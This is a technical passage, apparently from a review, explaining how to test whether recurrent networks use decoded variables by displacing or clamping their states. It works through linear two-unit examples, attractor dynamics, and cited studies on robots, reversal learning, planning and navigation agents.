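Training can produce an even sharper separation. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained networks in which a pool of inhibitory units divides each unit's drive. When the task was to hold an angle in memory, the eigenvalues formed one group near 1 and another near 0, with a clear gap between them. Displacements along the ring of remembered angles therefore persist, while most others vanish almost at once. When the networks had to update the angle continuously from a velocity signal, intermediate eigenvalues partly filled the gap. Gu and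 colleagues argue that the network needs these to pass the velocity signal to the ring. In such a network, an off-manifold push may last long enough to have an effect.

Fast decay of displacements off the manifold helps a network tolerate imperfect weights, regardless of what the directions mean or what the network computes. *Inducing fast-slow separation enables robust learning of complex dynamics* (2026) calls a set of states normally attracting if the dynamics contract sufficiently faster across the set than along it. Such a set survives small changes in the network's weights. In simulations, two constructions with this property kept their attractor in 93% and 87% of runs after a small change to the internal weights, while a random construction without it lost its attractor in 74% of runs.

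A displacement that fades can still matter while it lasts. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined a network on a simplified version of the review task, in which "extremely" strengthened only the next word and "not" reversed sentiment for four steps. The network had one persistent direction for the running total and decaying directions for the effects of these modifiers. Until it decays, a displacement along the "not" directions should change how the following words alter the total. An analysis limited to persistent directions would miss this effect.

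### Where activity lies and which pushes last

Most pushes are a mixture of eigenvectors. If J has a full set of them, the displacement after k steps is

J^k d = Σ λₐ^k rₐ (ℓₐ · d)

The rₐ are the right eigenvectors, the directions described above. The ℓₐ are the left eigenvectors, the rows of the inverse of the matrix whose columns are the rₐ. The product ℓₐ · d is the amount of the push that goes into direction rₐ. Once the fast terms have decayed, a network with one eigenvalue near 1 is left with r₁(ℓ₁ · d). This lasting change is always along r₁, but ℓ₁ determines its size for a given push.

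Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that, at each fixed point, r₁ lined up with the curve of fixed points along which the network keeps its running total. The left eigenvector ℓ₁ measured how much each word would add to that total. Positive and negative words had large values of opposite sign, and neutral words had values near zero.

This distinction matters for perturbation experiments because r₁ is much easier to estimate from ordinary recordings than ℓ₁. Natural activity spreads out along r₁, so principal component analysis will often find it. Estimating ℓ₁ requires a good model of the dynamics or a direct perturbation of the state.

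### Three two-unit networks

The smallest useful examples are linear networks with two units and the readout h₁. Each follows h(t+1) = W h(t), and normal inputs move the state only along the network's line of natural states.

- Network A: W = [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]]
- Network B: W = [[1, 2], [0, 0.5]]
- Network C: W = [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 1]]

All three have the same eigenvalues, 1 and 0.5, but they respond very differently. The table gives the change in h₁ at the moment of the push, over the next three steps, and in the long run.

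| Network | Natural states | Left eigenvector for λ = 1 | Change in h₁ after a push of (1, 0) | Change in h₁ after a push of (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | h₂ = 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 1, 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 → 0 |
| B | h₂ = 0 | (1, 4) | 1, 1, 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 2, 3, 3.5 → 4 |
| C | h₁ = h₂ | (0, 1) | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 → 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 → 1 |

In network A, unit 1 holds a value, unit 2's value decays, and the two units are not connected. Pushing h₂ moves the state off the manifold, but, as one might naively expect, the displacement halves at every step and never reaches the readout.

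Network B has the same natural states and the same readout as A, so no one could distinguish the two by recording normal activity. But in B, unit 2 feeds unit 1 with a weight of 2. A push of (0, 1) leaves the readout unchanged at first. After one step, h₁ has risen by 2 and the displacement in h₂ has shrunk to 0.5. The next step adds 1 to h₁, the one after adds 0.5, and the total added approaches 4. The left eigenvector gives this total directly, since (1, 4) · (0, 1) = 4. A push of the same size along the manifold changes h₁ by only 1.

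In the same network, a push of (4, −1) immediately raises the readout from 0 to 4. But the push lies exactly along the eigenvector with λ = 0.5, so the readout falls to 2, then 1, and eventually back to 0. An experimenter who measured the readout only right after the push would wrongly conclude that the push had set the stored value to 4.

B behaves this way because its dynamics are non-normal, meaning its eigenvectors are not orthogonal. They are (1, 0) and (4, −1), only about 14 degrees apart. The push (0, 1) equals 4 × (1, 0) minus (4, −1), and the effects of these two large pieces on h₁ cancel at first. The second piece then decays and leaves the first behind. If the eigenvectors were orthogonal and no eigenvalue had magnitude above 1, no displacement could grow.

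For any readout with a row of weights c, a push d changes the output k steps later by c J^k d. For network B, c J^k is (1, 0) at the moment of the push, then (1, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 3.5), so the readout becomes steadily more sensitive to unit 2. In a linear network with N units, a push never affects the output if c J^k d is zero for every k from 0 to N − 1. For network A, the second entry of c J^k is always zero, so a push to h₂ never affects the output.

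This complicates the use of off-manifold pushes as controls, because a control that changes behaviour is not, by itself, evidence against use. In A, the off-manifold push has no effect on the output and a push along the manifold changes it, which is clear evidence of use. In B, h₁ is also the stored value that drives the output, but the off-manifold push has four times the effect of the on-manifold push because it moves h₁ indirectly. To detect this, the experimenter has to keep decoding h₁ after the push and check whether the output follows it.

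In network C, unit 2 holds the value and unit 1 copies it for the readout. Natural states lie on h₁ = h₂, so the stored value can be decoded perfectly from h₁, which also drives the output. Yet a push to h₁ alone fades, because unit 2 keeps its old value and unit 1 soon copies it again. A push to h₂ alone persists and spreads to h₁. A push of (1, 1), which moves the state along the manifold, changes the output immediately and permanently.

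In C, any decoder whose two weights add up to 1 is perfect on natural activity, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Pushing along (1, 0) leaves no lasting change, but pushing along (0.5, 0.5), the decoder with the smallest weights, moves the state along the manifold. An experimenter who pushes along a decoder's axis could therefore get a null result or a success depending on which of these decoders the software returned. Moving the state to another natural state avoids this problem.

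### When the best push is orthogonal to the memory

Larger networks often behave like network B. Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, asked which starting state leaves the strongest memory after a delay. They proved that, in a linear network and for a long enough delay, the best direction is the most amplifying mode, the direction that generates the most distinguishable activity over time. If the connections are symmetric, this is also the direction in which the memory persists, but otherwise the two directions usually differ. In random networks without symmetry, they become closer to orthogonal as the network grows.

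The result carried over to nonlinear networks trained to remember one of six cues. Stroud and colleagues restricted the starting activity either to the subspace that holds the final memories or to the subspace orthogonal to it. Networks with symmetric connections performed substantially worse when they started in the orthogonal subspace. Networks without the symmetry constraint performed well when they started there, but worse when they started in the memory subspace.

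A memory loaded this way takes time to reach its final form, so a push along the persistent direction is better if the network has to respond immediately.

Stroud and colleagues also found signs of this strategy in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. A decoder trained on activity late in the delay performed near chance during the cue, although one trained on the cue period identified the cue's location well. Early activity also fitted the amplifying pattern in a linear model of the recordings. These results are good evidence that the early and late codes differ, but weaker evidence that the early code causes the late one, since nobody displaced the activity.

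The finding also gives a practical reason to treat the manifold as changing from moment to moment, as Jazayeri and Afraz prefer, because a push along the amplifying direction may be natural during the cue but not late in the delay.

### Thresholds, basins and timing

In a linear network, doubling a push doubles its effect, and the effect doesn't depend on the starting state. Nonlinear networks generally have neither property. With f = tanh, a unit whose total input is near 0 passes on almost all of a small change in that input, but a unit whose input is 2 passes on only about 7% of it. With rectified units, a small change to the input of a silent unit has no effect unless it takes the unit past its threshold.

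Larger pushes can also move the state from one attractor's basin, the set of states that flow to it, into another's. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) simulates three competing models of decision-making: decay toward a point attractor, accumulation along a line attractor, and settling into one of two wells. These models can produce indistinguishable trajectories during normal operation, but a push can distinguish them. The effect of the push fades in the point-attractor model and persists in the line-attractor model if the push is along the line. In the two-well model, it either fades or switches the decision.

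In the two-well model, the decision coordinate x follows

dx/dt = −0.6x³ + 2x + 0.1

This network has stable states at about 1.85 and −1.80, with a boundary between their basins at about −0.05. If the network has settled at 1.85, a push of −1.8 moves it to 0.05, still on the original side of the boundary, and it returns to 1.85, but a push of −2.0 moves it across the boundary to −0.15 and the decision flips. A Jacobian measured at 1.85 would predict that both pushes fade.

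In the same model, the effect of a push depends on its timing. If x is still at −0.1 early in a trial, a push of +0.1 takes it over the boundary and determines the outcome. Once the state has settled, a push eighteen times as large can fail to change the outcome. A perturbation that has no effect late in a trial could therefore have a strong effect earlier.

Tolle and colleagues simulated recordings in which they overwrote coordinates at random times, then fitted linear and nonlinear models to them. The linear model recovered the point and line attractors but merged the two wells into one, so it could not have predicted a switch between them. The nonlinear model recovered all three kinds of dynamics. Perturbation data therefore help only if the fitted model can represent the system's dynamics.

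Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, found a similar sensitivity in a trained network by changing its weights rather than its state. They rebuilt the weight matrix by adding its components one at a time, largest first. With 60 components, the network made the correct choice in the two conditions they examined. Adding the 61st substantially changed the local dynamics only in the region that activity passes through at the start of a trial. However, trials that should have reached one choice's endpoint then reached the other's, because the later dynamics did not correct the early error.

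Attractors can also be spaced along what looks like a continuous manifold. When Gu and colleagues trained standard gated networks to track an angle, the networks mostly formed alternating stable points and saddles around a ring. A saddle attracts states along some directions and repels them along others. If a push along the ring is small, the state slides back to the stable point it came from, so the effect of even an on-manifold push can fade. A larger push moves the state to the next stable point.

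The effect of a displacement also depends on the network's inputs. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) examined a network that receives two streams of evidence, motion and colour, and has to add up only the one that a context signal marks as relevant. In each context, the left eigenvector of the persistent direction (called the selection vector in the paper) was nearly orthogonal to the irrelevant input. A push along the motion input would therefore have a lasting effect when motion is relevant and almost none when colour is relevant, although the weights are the same.

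To make a small-push calculation credible, the experimenter should at least check that halving the push halves the effect and that reversing the push's sign reverses the effect. If either check fails, the push is too large for the linear prediction, and the result applies only to a push of that size at that moment.

### How many directions can have a lasting effect

*Latent computing by biological neural networks* considers networks whose recurrent weights factor as W = MN, where N has only K rows. The units influence one another only through the K numbers κ = Nh, so a push d with Nd = 0 changes neither κ nor the recurrent drive to any unit. In the simple update rule used above, the push is gone after one step. In a network whose units also leak, it fades as exp(−t/τ), where τ is the time constant of a single unit. These results are exact, so they hold for pushes of any size.

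The framework therefore predicts that effective perturbations span only K dimensions, however many dimensions the activity occupies. If the manifold is curved, the activity can occupy far more than K dimensions, and counting principal components would greatly overestimate the number of ways to influence the computation.

A neuron can also be tuned to a variable without contributing to it, because its tuning depends on M and its influence depends on N. Unit 1 in network C similarly follows the stored value perfectly but sends nothing back to unit 2. One demonstration of the framework used a network that stores two bits as four stable states. To this were added 100 neurons that responded to the stored bits but had no weight in κ, and then random connections among all the neurons. Pushing the original neurons changed the stored bits, but when the added neurons were pushed, the bits stayed the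 same and the network quickly returned to its previous activity.

The prediction depends on the weights being low-rank, which they often aren't in trained networks. Results from Krause and colleagues suggest that a weaker version still holds. In one example, a 100-unit network needed the 88 largest components of its weight matrix to perform a context-dependent decision task normally. But when they ranked directions by how much removing each one changed the local dynamics, 27 were enough on the side of the matrix that receives activity, and 15 on the side that sends it out. The number of effective directions was well below the number of units but above the number of task variables.

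A push with Nd = 0 can still briefly change the output if the readout depends on directions outside the span of N's rows. Testing the prediction properly in a brain would require control over thousands of individual cells, because a few stimulation patterns can't show that all the other directions are ineffective.

### Aligned and oblique networks

How long a push along the readout's own weights lasts depends on how the readout relates to the rest of the activity. For a single output, the relation is

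output = ρ × ‖w‖ × ‖h‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the readout weights, ‖h‖ is the length of the state, and ρ is the correlation between them. The task fixes the output, and stable dynamics need fairly large activity. A network with small readout weights therefore needs a high correlation, and one with large readout weights needs a low one. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* calls the first kind aligned and the second oblique.

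In a task that required a network to produce a rotation in either direction, the two leading principal components reproduced the output almost perfectly in an aligned network (R² = 0.99) and hardly at all in an oblique one (R² = 0.005). The oblique network needed eight components to reconstruct the output well, even though five captured 90% of its activity.

The researchers then displaced each network once, either along the readout weights or along the leading component, and let it run. In the aligned network, both pushes had visible long-term effects. In the oblique network, the push along the readout weights immediately sent the output to about 80, but the network soon returned to its normal rhythm. A push of the same size along the leading component permanently shifted the phase of the rhythm. Across five tasks, the two kinds of push had about equal long-term effects on aligned networks,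 while oblique networks were much less affected by pushes along the readout weights than by pushes along the leading component.

Oblique networks respond this way because of feedback they acquire during training. Large readout weights amplify any noise along their direction, so training with noise produces negative feedback that suppresses it. The same feedback suppresses an experimenter's push along the readout. Positive feedback along the leading components sustains the rhythm, and a push there changes the rhythm.

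The time of measurement therefore matters. The researchers scored performance only from five time units after the push, which excludes the initial jump. An animal that makes its choice sooner might act on the jump before the feedback removes it. In tests of artificial networks, the readout weights are also worth checking before training, because the default settings in standard software make them large, which favours oblique dynamics.

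Brains seem to vary in how strongly the readout correlates with the activity. In the motor cortex of monkeys turning a pedal, the correlation between the fitted readout and the activity was only 0.04 to 0.07. It was 0.17 to 0.23 in brain-computer interface experiments, where the experimenters set the readout themselves and usually placed it within the leading components. If the simulations are a good guide, a brief push along the readout should fade faster in the pedal task than in the interface experiments, but recordings of undisturbed activity can't confirm this.

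## Displacing the state once and letting the network run

The simplest perturbation experiment changes the state at one moment and then lets the network run. If the track-running agent uses its location coordinate to decide where to stop, changing that coordinate once should change where it stops.

### Comparing a displaced copy with an undisturbed one

The experimenter chooses a step t₀, a direction u of length one and a size s, and replaces the state h(t₀) with

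h(t₀) + s u

After the push, the network follows its normal update rule. In an artificial network, the experimenter can also run a second copy with the same weights, inputs and random noise but no push, so any difference between the copies comes from the push.

The experimenter should measure how far apart the two copies' states are, how far the displaced state is from the nearest natural state, and how the behaviour differs. The first distance can stay large when the second is zero. Suppose the manifold is a ring of radius 1 and the push permanently shifts the state 60 degrees around it. The copies then stay a distance of 1 apart for the rest of the trial, even though the displaced copy is on the manifold. The first distance alone would suggest that the network never recovered, and the second that the push did nothing.

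### Choosing sizes, moments and repeats

A single push gives little information, so it makes sense to test a range of sizes in both directions. For the track-running agent, a plot of the stop's shift against the size of the push should be a straight line. A flat line followed by a sudden jump would suggest that large pushes move the state into another attractor's basin. A push of size zero should leave the two copies identical, so it serves as a check on the code.

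The experimenter should time the push relative to an event in the task, such as reaching the point ten units before the reward zone, because the same clock time falls at different stages of the task on fast and slow trials. The experimenter should also try pushing at several different moments.

Rerunning a trial with the same starting state, inputs and noise gives the same result, so repeats have to vary at least one of them. Repeats should also include networks trained from different initial weights. Two networks can solve the same task in different ways, so running more trials on one network doesn't show whether the result holds for others.

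Random pushes of the same size, at the same moment, are a weak control because they mostly move the state off the manifold, but they do detect a network so fragile that any push of that size changes its behaviour. If the chosen direction were no different from n random ones, it would still have the largest effect with probability 1/(n + 1), so the experimenter needs at least 19 random directions to reduce this probability to 5%.

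### Shifting the rhythm of a walking robot

In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) displaced the state of a network that controls a simulated four-legged robot. Every 20 milliseconds, the network receives signals about the body's speed and orientation, the joints and the commanded speed, and sets the torque at 12 joints. The network's memory is an LSTM with 128 cells. Each cell holds two numbers, so the recurrent state has 256 entries.

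When the robot walks, this state goes round a loop once per gait cycle. Rush and colleagues pushed it along the first principal component while it was already moving in that direction. The activity returned to its usual pattern in less than half a gait cycle, but with a shift in phase, so the robot was at a different point in its stride than it would otherwise have been. The same push later, when the state was moving at right angles to it, had almost no effect on the gait.

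A simple model of a rhythm behaves in the same way. Suppose the state circles at a steady rate on a ring of radius 1, and any error in the radius decays. An outward push of 0.5 changes only the radius, so its effect fades completely. A push of 0.5 along the direction of travel moves the state about 27 degrees further around the ring and slightly increases the radius. The radius returns to 1, but nothing in the model corrects the angle, so the shift around the ring is permanent.

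The journal version, *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2024), describes a third push, along the fourth principal component. It had little effect, although it was tangential to the path in a plot of the first and fourth components. The loop's shape may explain this. In the first two components, the loop is roughly an ellipse, so the state moves fastest along component 2 when it has stopped moving along component 1. A push that looks tangential in a plot of components 1 and 4 can therefore be almost orthogonal to the full movement, which is mostly along component 2 at that moment. It's safer to calculate the tangent in the full space.

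The lasting phase shift is evidence that the recurrent state influences the gait. If the state only copied the legs' position, it should have returned to the legs' phase after the push, just as unit 1 in network C returns to the value held by unit 2. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers tried each of the three pushes only once, didn't sweep over push sizes or test random directions, and didn't predict how large the phase shift should be.

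### Delaying and hastening a change of choice

A larger experiment tested a decoded variable with a clearer meaning. In *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025) trained networks on a task with two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%. At some point these probabilities swap. One unrewarded choice is weak evidence of a swap, so the network must accumulate evidence over several trials before switching its choice. The researchers trained the networks to imitate an ideal statistical observer and switch a few trials after the swap. They analysed 40 networks, each on 20 blocks of 36 trials.

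To find a direction for the probability that a swap has happened, they regressed each unit's activity on this probability and other task variables. The resulting vector describes how activity changes with the probability, so using it avoids the problem of pushing along a decoder's weights. A push along the vector should make the network switch sooner, and a push the opposite way should make it switch later.

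Kim and colleagues pushed the state with a 50-millisecond pulse of input, delivered together with the cue to choose. They read the choice from a window that opened 50 milliseconds after the pulse ended. The units have a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so without recurrent connections only about 8% of the displacement would remain when the window opened. In the networks, which do have these connections, the change in reversal-probability activity peaked at the end of the pulse and decayed gradually, while the change in choice activity grew more slowly and peaked during the choice window. This resembles network B, where a displacement in one direction later moves the output in another.

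As predicted, pushes against the vector delayed the switch, and pushes along it on the trials before the switch brought it forward. Both effects grew with the strength of the push, which ranged from 0.5 to 4 times the vector, and both were significantly stronger than those of a random vector whose entries had the same standard deviation. The two opposite pushes are a better control for each other than the random vector is. They have the same length and lie along the same line, so general damage to the network can't easily explain their opposite effects.

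The result is good evidence that the networks use the concept, but it confirms only the direction of the effect, not its size. Kim and colleagues scaled the push as a multiple of the vector, not in units of probability, so they could not predict how many trials the switch should move. They measured the fraction of blocks in which the switch came later or earlier. A gradual rise in this fraction with push strength doesn't show that each network responds gradually, because every block could have a sharp threshold at a different strength.

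The effects were also asymmetric. Pushing against the vector raised the activity that favours the original option, but pushing along it barely lowered that activity, possibly because a network already about to switch has little room to move further in that direction. A linear model with equal and opposite effects would not fit these results.

Kim and colleagues found a related pattern in recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex. On the trial before a switch, choice activity tended to be lower when reversal-probability activity was higher than average. They describe such fluctuations as natural perturbations, but the fluctuations were not randomised, and they say the causal link in the monkeys still needs testing.

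### Pushing a plan toward another path

The coordinate in an experiment can also describe something that hasn't happened yet. In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 800 units to collect rewards in a maze with 16 locations, where the reward at each location changed from step to step. Each network received the rewards in advance and had time to plan before it moved. They could decode from a network's activity where it would be after one action, two actions, and so on.

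For the perturbation, the experimenters built a maze problem with two good routes from location 0 to location 10. The better route passes through locations 1, 2 and 6, with a reward of 1.0 at each, and the other passes through 4, 8 and 9, with a reward of 0.7 at each. The network reliably settled on the better route. The experimenters then pushed the network's activity along the direction that predicts being at location 8 after two actions.

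A push of strength 0.3 did not change the plan. A push of strength 10 switched the plan to the whole alternative route, including the steps that the experimenters had not pushed. The change in those other steps is the informative part of the result. A push along the direction for location 8 almost has to change the decoded location for the second action, but it has no such direct effect on the decoded locations for the first and third, so the recurrent connections must have changed those.

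Jensen and colleagues predicted that a network with attractors would resist small pushes and be more sensitive to a push toward another plausible plan than to a random one. They therefore repeated the analysis with equally large pushes in a random direction, and concluded that the trained networks have attractor dynamics.

This push, however, was a constant extra input rather than a single jump. It lasted for 100 network updates, or 20 time constants, so the network had time to settle while the push was still on. The period after the push was removed is closer to a displacement experiment. In a network that Jensen and colleagues had designed by hand to plan in this way, the alternative route remained, so it was a second stable plan. The trained network went back to the better route, so it had only one stable plan without the push. Measurements made only during the push would not have shown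 this difference.

The experiment also measured the decoded plan, not the agent's moves. It shows that one part of the plan influences the others, but showing that the agent uses the plan would require an effect on its behaviour. A natural next step would be to let the agent move during the push. If it uses the plan, it should go to location 4 first instead of location 1.

### Recovery from undirected noise

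Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, disturbed a navigation network with random noise instead of choosing a direction. The network has 500 recurrent units and has to work out its location from only its velocity and a label for the room it is in. The researchers ran it along 1,000 paths of 800 steps in a square room. At step 400 they added independent Gaussian noise to every recurrent unit, with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.1 or 1, and set any negative activity to zero.

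After the noise, the maps of where in the room each unit was active changed at first but later returned to their usual pattern. The return took longer after stronger noise. Training had not included such noise.

This tests stability. It can't show that the network uses its location coordinate, because the noise doesn't correspond to any particular change of location, so we can't predict how the network should respond. Like other random pushes, the noise also lies mostly outside the few directions in which location varies. A network could recover equally well even if nothing downstream depended on location.

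A test of use would replace the network's state with one it would naturally have at another specific place, say one metre further east. The network's estimate of its location should then move one metre east, and later movements should add to the new estimate. If the estimate quickly returned to the true location, the network would be more stable, but the experiment would give less evidence of use.

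### When the input undoes the push

A return to normal activity doesn't prove that the recurrent connections brought the state back, because new input may have done so. A peer reviewer of an earlier version of the navigation study, *Decoding the Cognitive map*, suggested that the noise might scramble the network's estimate of its location, which the network then recovers from its encounters with the walls. Pettersen and colleagues had run a control in which they removed the velocity input when they added the noise. The reviewer pointed out that the network then returned to normal activity only after small amounts of noise.

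The firing maps support the reviewer's reading. If every location were equally stable, any part of the noise that shifted the network's estimate of location would persist. The shift would differ from path to path, so maps that combine many paths would stay blurred after strong noise. The maps recovered, so something must have corrected the estimate, and the recurrent connections alone have no information about where the agent really is.

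Sensory input also matters for the walking robot. When Rush and colleagues set this input to zero, the recurrent state spiralled into one of two stable points near the middle of the walking loop. The loop is therefore not an attractor of the recurrent network by itself, and the quick return after an orthogonal push must depend at least partly on sensory input. In the journal version, they held every recurrent unit at its average value, and the robot still walked, though more slowly, at 1.6 metres per second. So the recurrent state influences the gait, but it doesn't have to vary for the robot to walk.

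An experimenter can separate these causes by repeating the same push under different inputs:

- With live input, the displaced network's actions change what it senses next. This is the right condition for measuring behaviour, but the senses can help to correct the state.
- With replayed input, the displaced network receives a recording from the undisturbed copy. The input no longer carries any information about the effects of the push, although it can still pull both copies toward the same activity.
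- With constant input, any return must come from the network's own dynamics under that input. The risk is that the network may leave its normal operating range, as the robot's does when its sensory input is zero.

If the state returns only with live input, the correction comes through the environment. If it also returns with replayed input but not with constant input, much of the correction comes from the changing input.

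### Pushing at the wrong moment

The effect of a push depends on its timing, so a null result from one moment is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept. In the reversal task, pushes that delayed the switch worked best on the trial when the network would normally have switched, and less well one or two trials earlier. An experimenter who tested only the earliest of these trials might have greatly underestimated the effect.

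Physical shoves to the robot show how much timing can matter. With the most robust controller, Rush and colleagues found that 98% of the simulated robots recovered from a sideways shove at the start of the gait cycle, but only 5% recovered from one 200 milliseconds later. These shoves moved the body rather than directly displacing the recurrent state, but the effect of displacing that state may depend on timing just as strongly.

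Testing every moment risks false positives. Ten push sizes at 20 moments make 200 comparisons, and about ten of them would be significant at the 5% level even if the push had no effect. It's better to use the prediction to choose the moments, or to search on some networks and confirm the result on others.

The push may also fade before the network uses the coordinate. At 2 metres per second, the robot in the journal version takes about 2.3 gait cycles per second, so half a cycle lasts about 11 control steps. If a push faded within about 11 steps and the decision came 50 steps after the push, a null result would show only that the network had restored the old value in time. The experimenter can move the push closer to the decision or, if the timing of the decision is unknown, clamp the coordinate at its new value.

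## Clamping coordinates at chosen values

A clamp resets the chosen coordinates at every time step, so the network can't restore their old values before it makes a decision. Clamping is a much stronger intervention than a single push because the clamped coordinates no longer respond to the input or to the rest of the network. Hawes and Nolan used a clamp to test whether their track-running agent relies on its location coordinate when it decides to stop.

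### How the low-dimensional activity clamp works

The agent's recurrent network has 512 rectified units. Four output layers turn its state into a value for stopping and a value for going, and the agent takes the action with the higher value. Hawes and Nolan recorded the state for 5,000 time steps and ran principal component analysis on the recording, which gave them the mean state μ and the table of components V. Their low-dimensional activity clamp then does the following at every time step:

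1. The network computes its state h as usual.
2. The experimenter converts the state to component values, z = Vᵀ(h − μ).
3. The experimenter overwrites the chosen values and leaves the rest alone, which gives z′.
4. The experimenter maps the result back to a full state, h′ = Vz′ + μ.
5. The altered state h′ goes both to the output layers, which choose the action, and to the recurrent weights, which compute the next state.

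If V contains all 512 components, the conversion loses nothing and only the overwritten components change.

Setting a component to zero fixes it at its average over the recording rather than switching it off, because the procedure subtracts the mean state in step 2 and adds it back in step 4. For example, if activity along some direction normally varies between 2 and 8 with an average of 5, clamping that component to zero holds the activity at 5. But the average is not always a natural value. The agent's location traces a loop in the first two components, so clamping both to zero probably puts the state inside the loop, where it may not correspond to any location.

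Unlike a single push, a clamp can have a lasting effect through a coordinate that stores nothing. In network C, one of the two-unit networks from earlier, unit 2 holds a value and unit 1 copies it for the readout, so a push to unit 1 soon fades. But clamping unit 1 at 1 keeps the output at 1 for as long as the clamp is on, even though the value stored in unit 2 never changes. A clamp can also act as a constant input that drives the network far outside its normal range. In network B, unit 2 feeds unit 1 with a weight of 2. A single push of 1 to unit 2 eventually raises the output by 4, but clamping unit 2 at 1 raises it by 2 at every step without limit.

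A clamp can also block a change that would otherwise move into other directions. In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) corrected a recurrent world model's state once, within a four-dimensional subspace. After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the correction's squared magnitude remained in that subspace, but the correction still redirected the model's later predictions. Holding those four coordinates fixed would be a different experiment from correcting them once.

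### Fixing the agent's location

For the main test, Hawes and Nolan took the average values of components 1 and 2 at a given track location and clamped the components at those values for whole trials, regardless of the agent's actual position. If the agent uses these components to tell where it is, it should try to stop when the clamped values correspond to the reward zone, between 95 and 105, and keep going when they correspond to somewhere else.

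Roughly speaking, when the experimenters clamped two components of the network state at values for locations far from the reward zone, the agent did not stop anywhere on the track, and when they used values for the reward zone or just before it, the agent stopped at locations all along the track. General damage can't easily explain both results, because the experimenters overwrote the same components in the same way and changed only the values. If damage had made the agent stop, it should have stopped with the far values too.

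Reward alone would be a poor measure here, because an agent that stops everywhere also stops in the reward zone and can earn a high reward without tracking its position. The distribution of stops along the track distinguishes such an agent from one that does track its position.

However, the two clamped components do not completely determine the action. The agent stopped at locations all along the track, and it moves only when it chooses to go, so it must have chosen to go between stops. Something other than the clamped components must have changed its choice.

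The clamp also affected trials on which the agent receives a cue while it is in the reward zone. The cue made the agent stop only when the clamp held its internal location close to the reward zone, even though the agent could in principle use the cue to stop correctly without keeping track of its location. Hawes and Nolan conclude that the cue does not fully override the internal location.

Another possible reason for this is that the clamp removed some of the cue's own effect. The cue affects the agent by changing its state, and the clamp erases any part of that change along components 1 and 2 before it reaches the output layers. An experimenter could check this by measuring how far the cue moves these two components in an unclamped agent. The trials without a cue avoid the problem, so they are the stronger evidence that the agent uses its location coordinate.

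A fixed clamp tests how location affects stopping, but not how the agent works out its location, because speed can no longer update the clamped components. It also can't test the more precise prediction that moving the coordinate forward by 10 units makes the agent stop about 10 units early. A moving clamp could test this by setting components 1 and 2 at each step to the values they usually have 10 units further along the track.

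### Testing sufficiency and necessity

Clamps can also show which components are sufficient for a task and which are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two similar tests for language models. Restoring part of the normal activity in a disrupted model tests whether that part is sufficient, while disrupting it in a normal model tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ. In their example, restoring a single neuron's output brings the behaviour back, but disrupting any of three components, including that neuron, harms it.

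Hawes and Nolan tested sufficiency by letting the first few components vary freely and clamping all the others to zero. They tested necessity by clamping one component to zero and letting the rest vary.

| Clamp | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the first 4 components vary | The agent tracks its location slightly less accurately, and performs worse |
| Only the first 15 vary | More than 99% of rewards at the training speeds |
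| More than the first 35 vary | More than 99% of rewards at new speeds |
| Component 1, 2 or 4 at zero | Location decoding and performance both suffer |
| Component 3 at zero | Matters only at new speeds |
| Component 5 at zero | The simulation fails |
| Component 6 at zero | Performance without a cue falls by 93%, but location decoding barely changes |

The results were similar across 92 successfully trained agents with different sizes, architectures and starting weights.

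The first four components are sufficient for tracking location but not for the whole task. They are sufficient only in a limited sense, because the other components are held at their average values and the network may depend on those averages. Component 3 mostly carries speed. Its average may be close enough to the correct value for the agent to manage at the training speeds, but it is misleading at new speeds. A necessity test run only under the training conditions would have missed this.

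The most surprising case is component 6, which accounts for only 4.1% of the variance. An experimenter who kept only the largest components might have discarded it. When it is clamped, the agent still represents its location well but rarely uses that to stop correctly when there is no cue. Oblique networks, whose output depends on directions outside the leading components, already gave a reason not to rank components by variance.

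Hawes and Nolan had component 6 clamped when they checked that activity stayed in its normal range. Their off-manifold contrast, an agent with enlarged recurrent weights, collected only 12.8% of its rewards. The activity check makes gross disruption an unlikely explanation for the result with component 6, but each unit can be within its usual range while the combination is unnatural, just as two natural coordinates can combine into an unnatural state. The check also covers only component 6. Clamping location creates a different mismatch, because components 1 and 2 stay at the values for one location while the rest of the state responds to a trial in which the agent is somewhere else.

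The result also doesn't show what component 6 represents. It may help to choose the action, carry some other memory, or provide a constant level of activity that the output layers need. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn against this kind of overreach across interpretability research. An intervention can show that changing something affects behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that it is the only mechanism behind that behaviour.

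### When removing a coordinate has no effect

In other networks, removing a perfectly decodable coordinate has almost no effect. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained ten 256-unit networks on a version of the motion-and-colour task described earlier, in which a context signal indicates which stream of evidence is relevant. The networks judged about 87% of trials correctly.

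They used regression to find a direction for each variable, then removed it from the state at every time step:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

where v has length one. Unlike the clamp described above, this sets the activity along v to zero rather than to its average. The context direction was almost perfectly predictive, with an R² above 0.999, but removing it, or any other single direction, changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

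The context signal is part of the networks' input at every step, so a network can recover the information as soon as the experimenter removes it from the state. The test therefore shows that the network doesn't need to remember the context along that direction, but it doesn't show that the network can do without the context. To test a memory this way, the experimenter should use a task in which the signal ends before the network has to use it.

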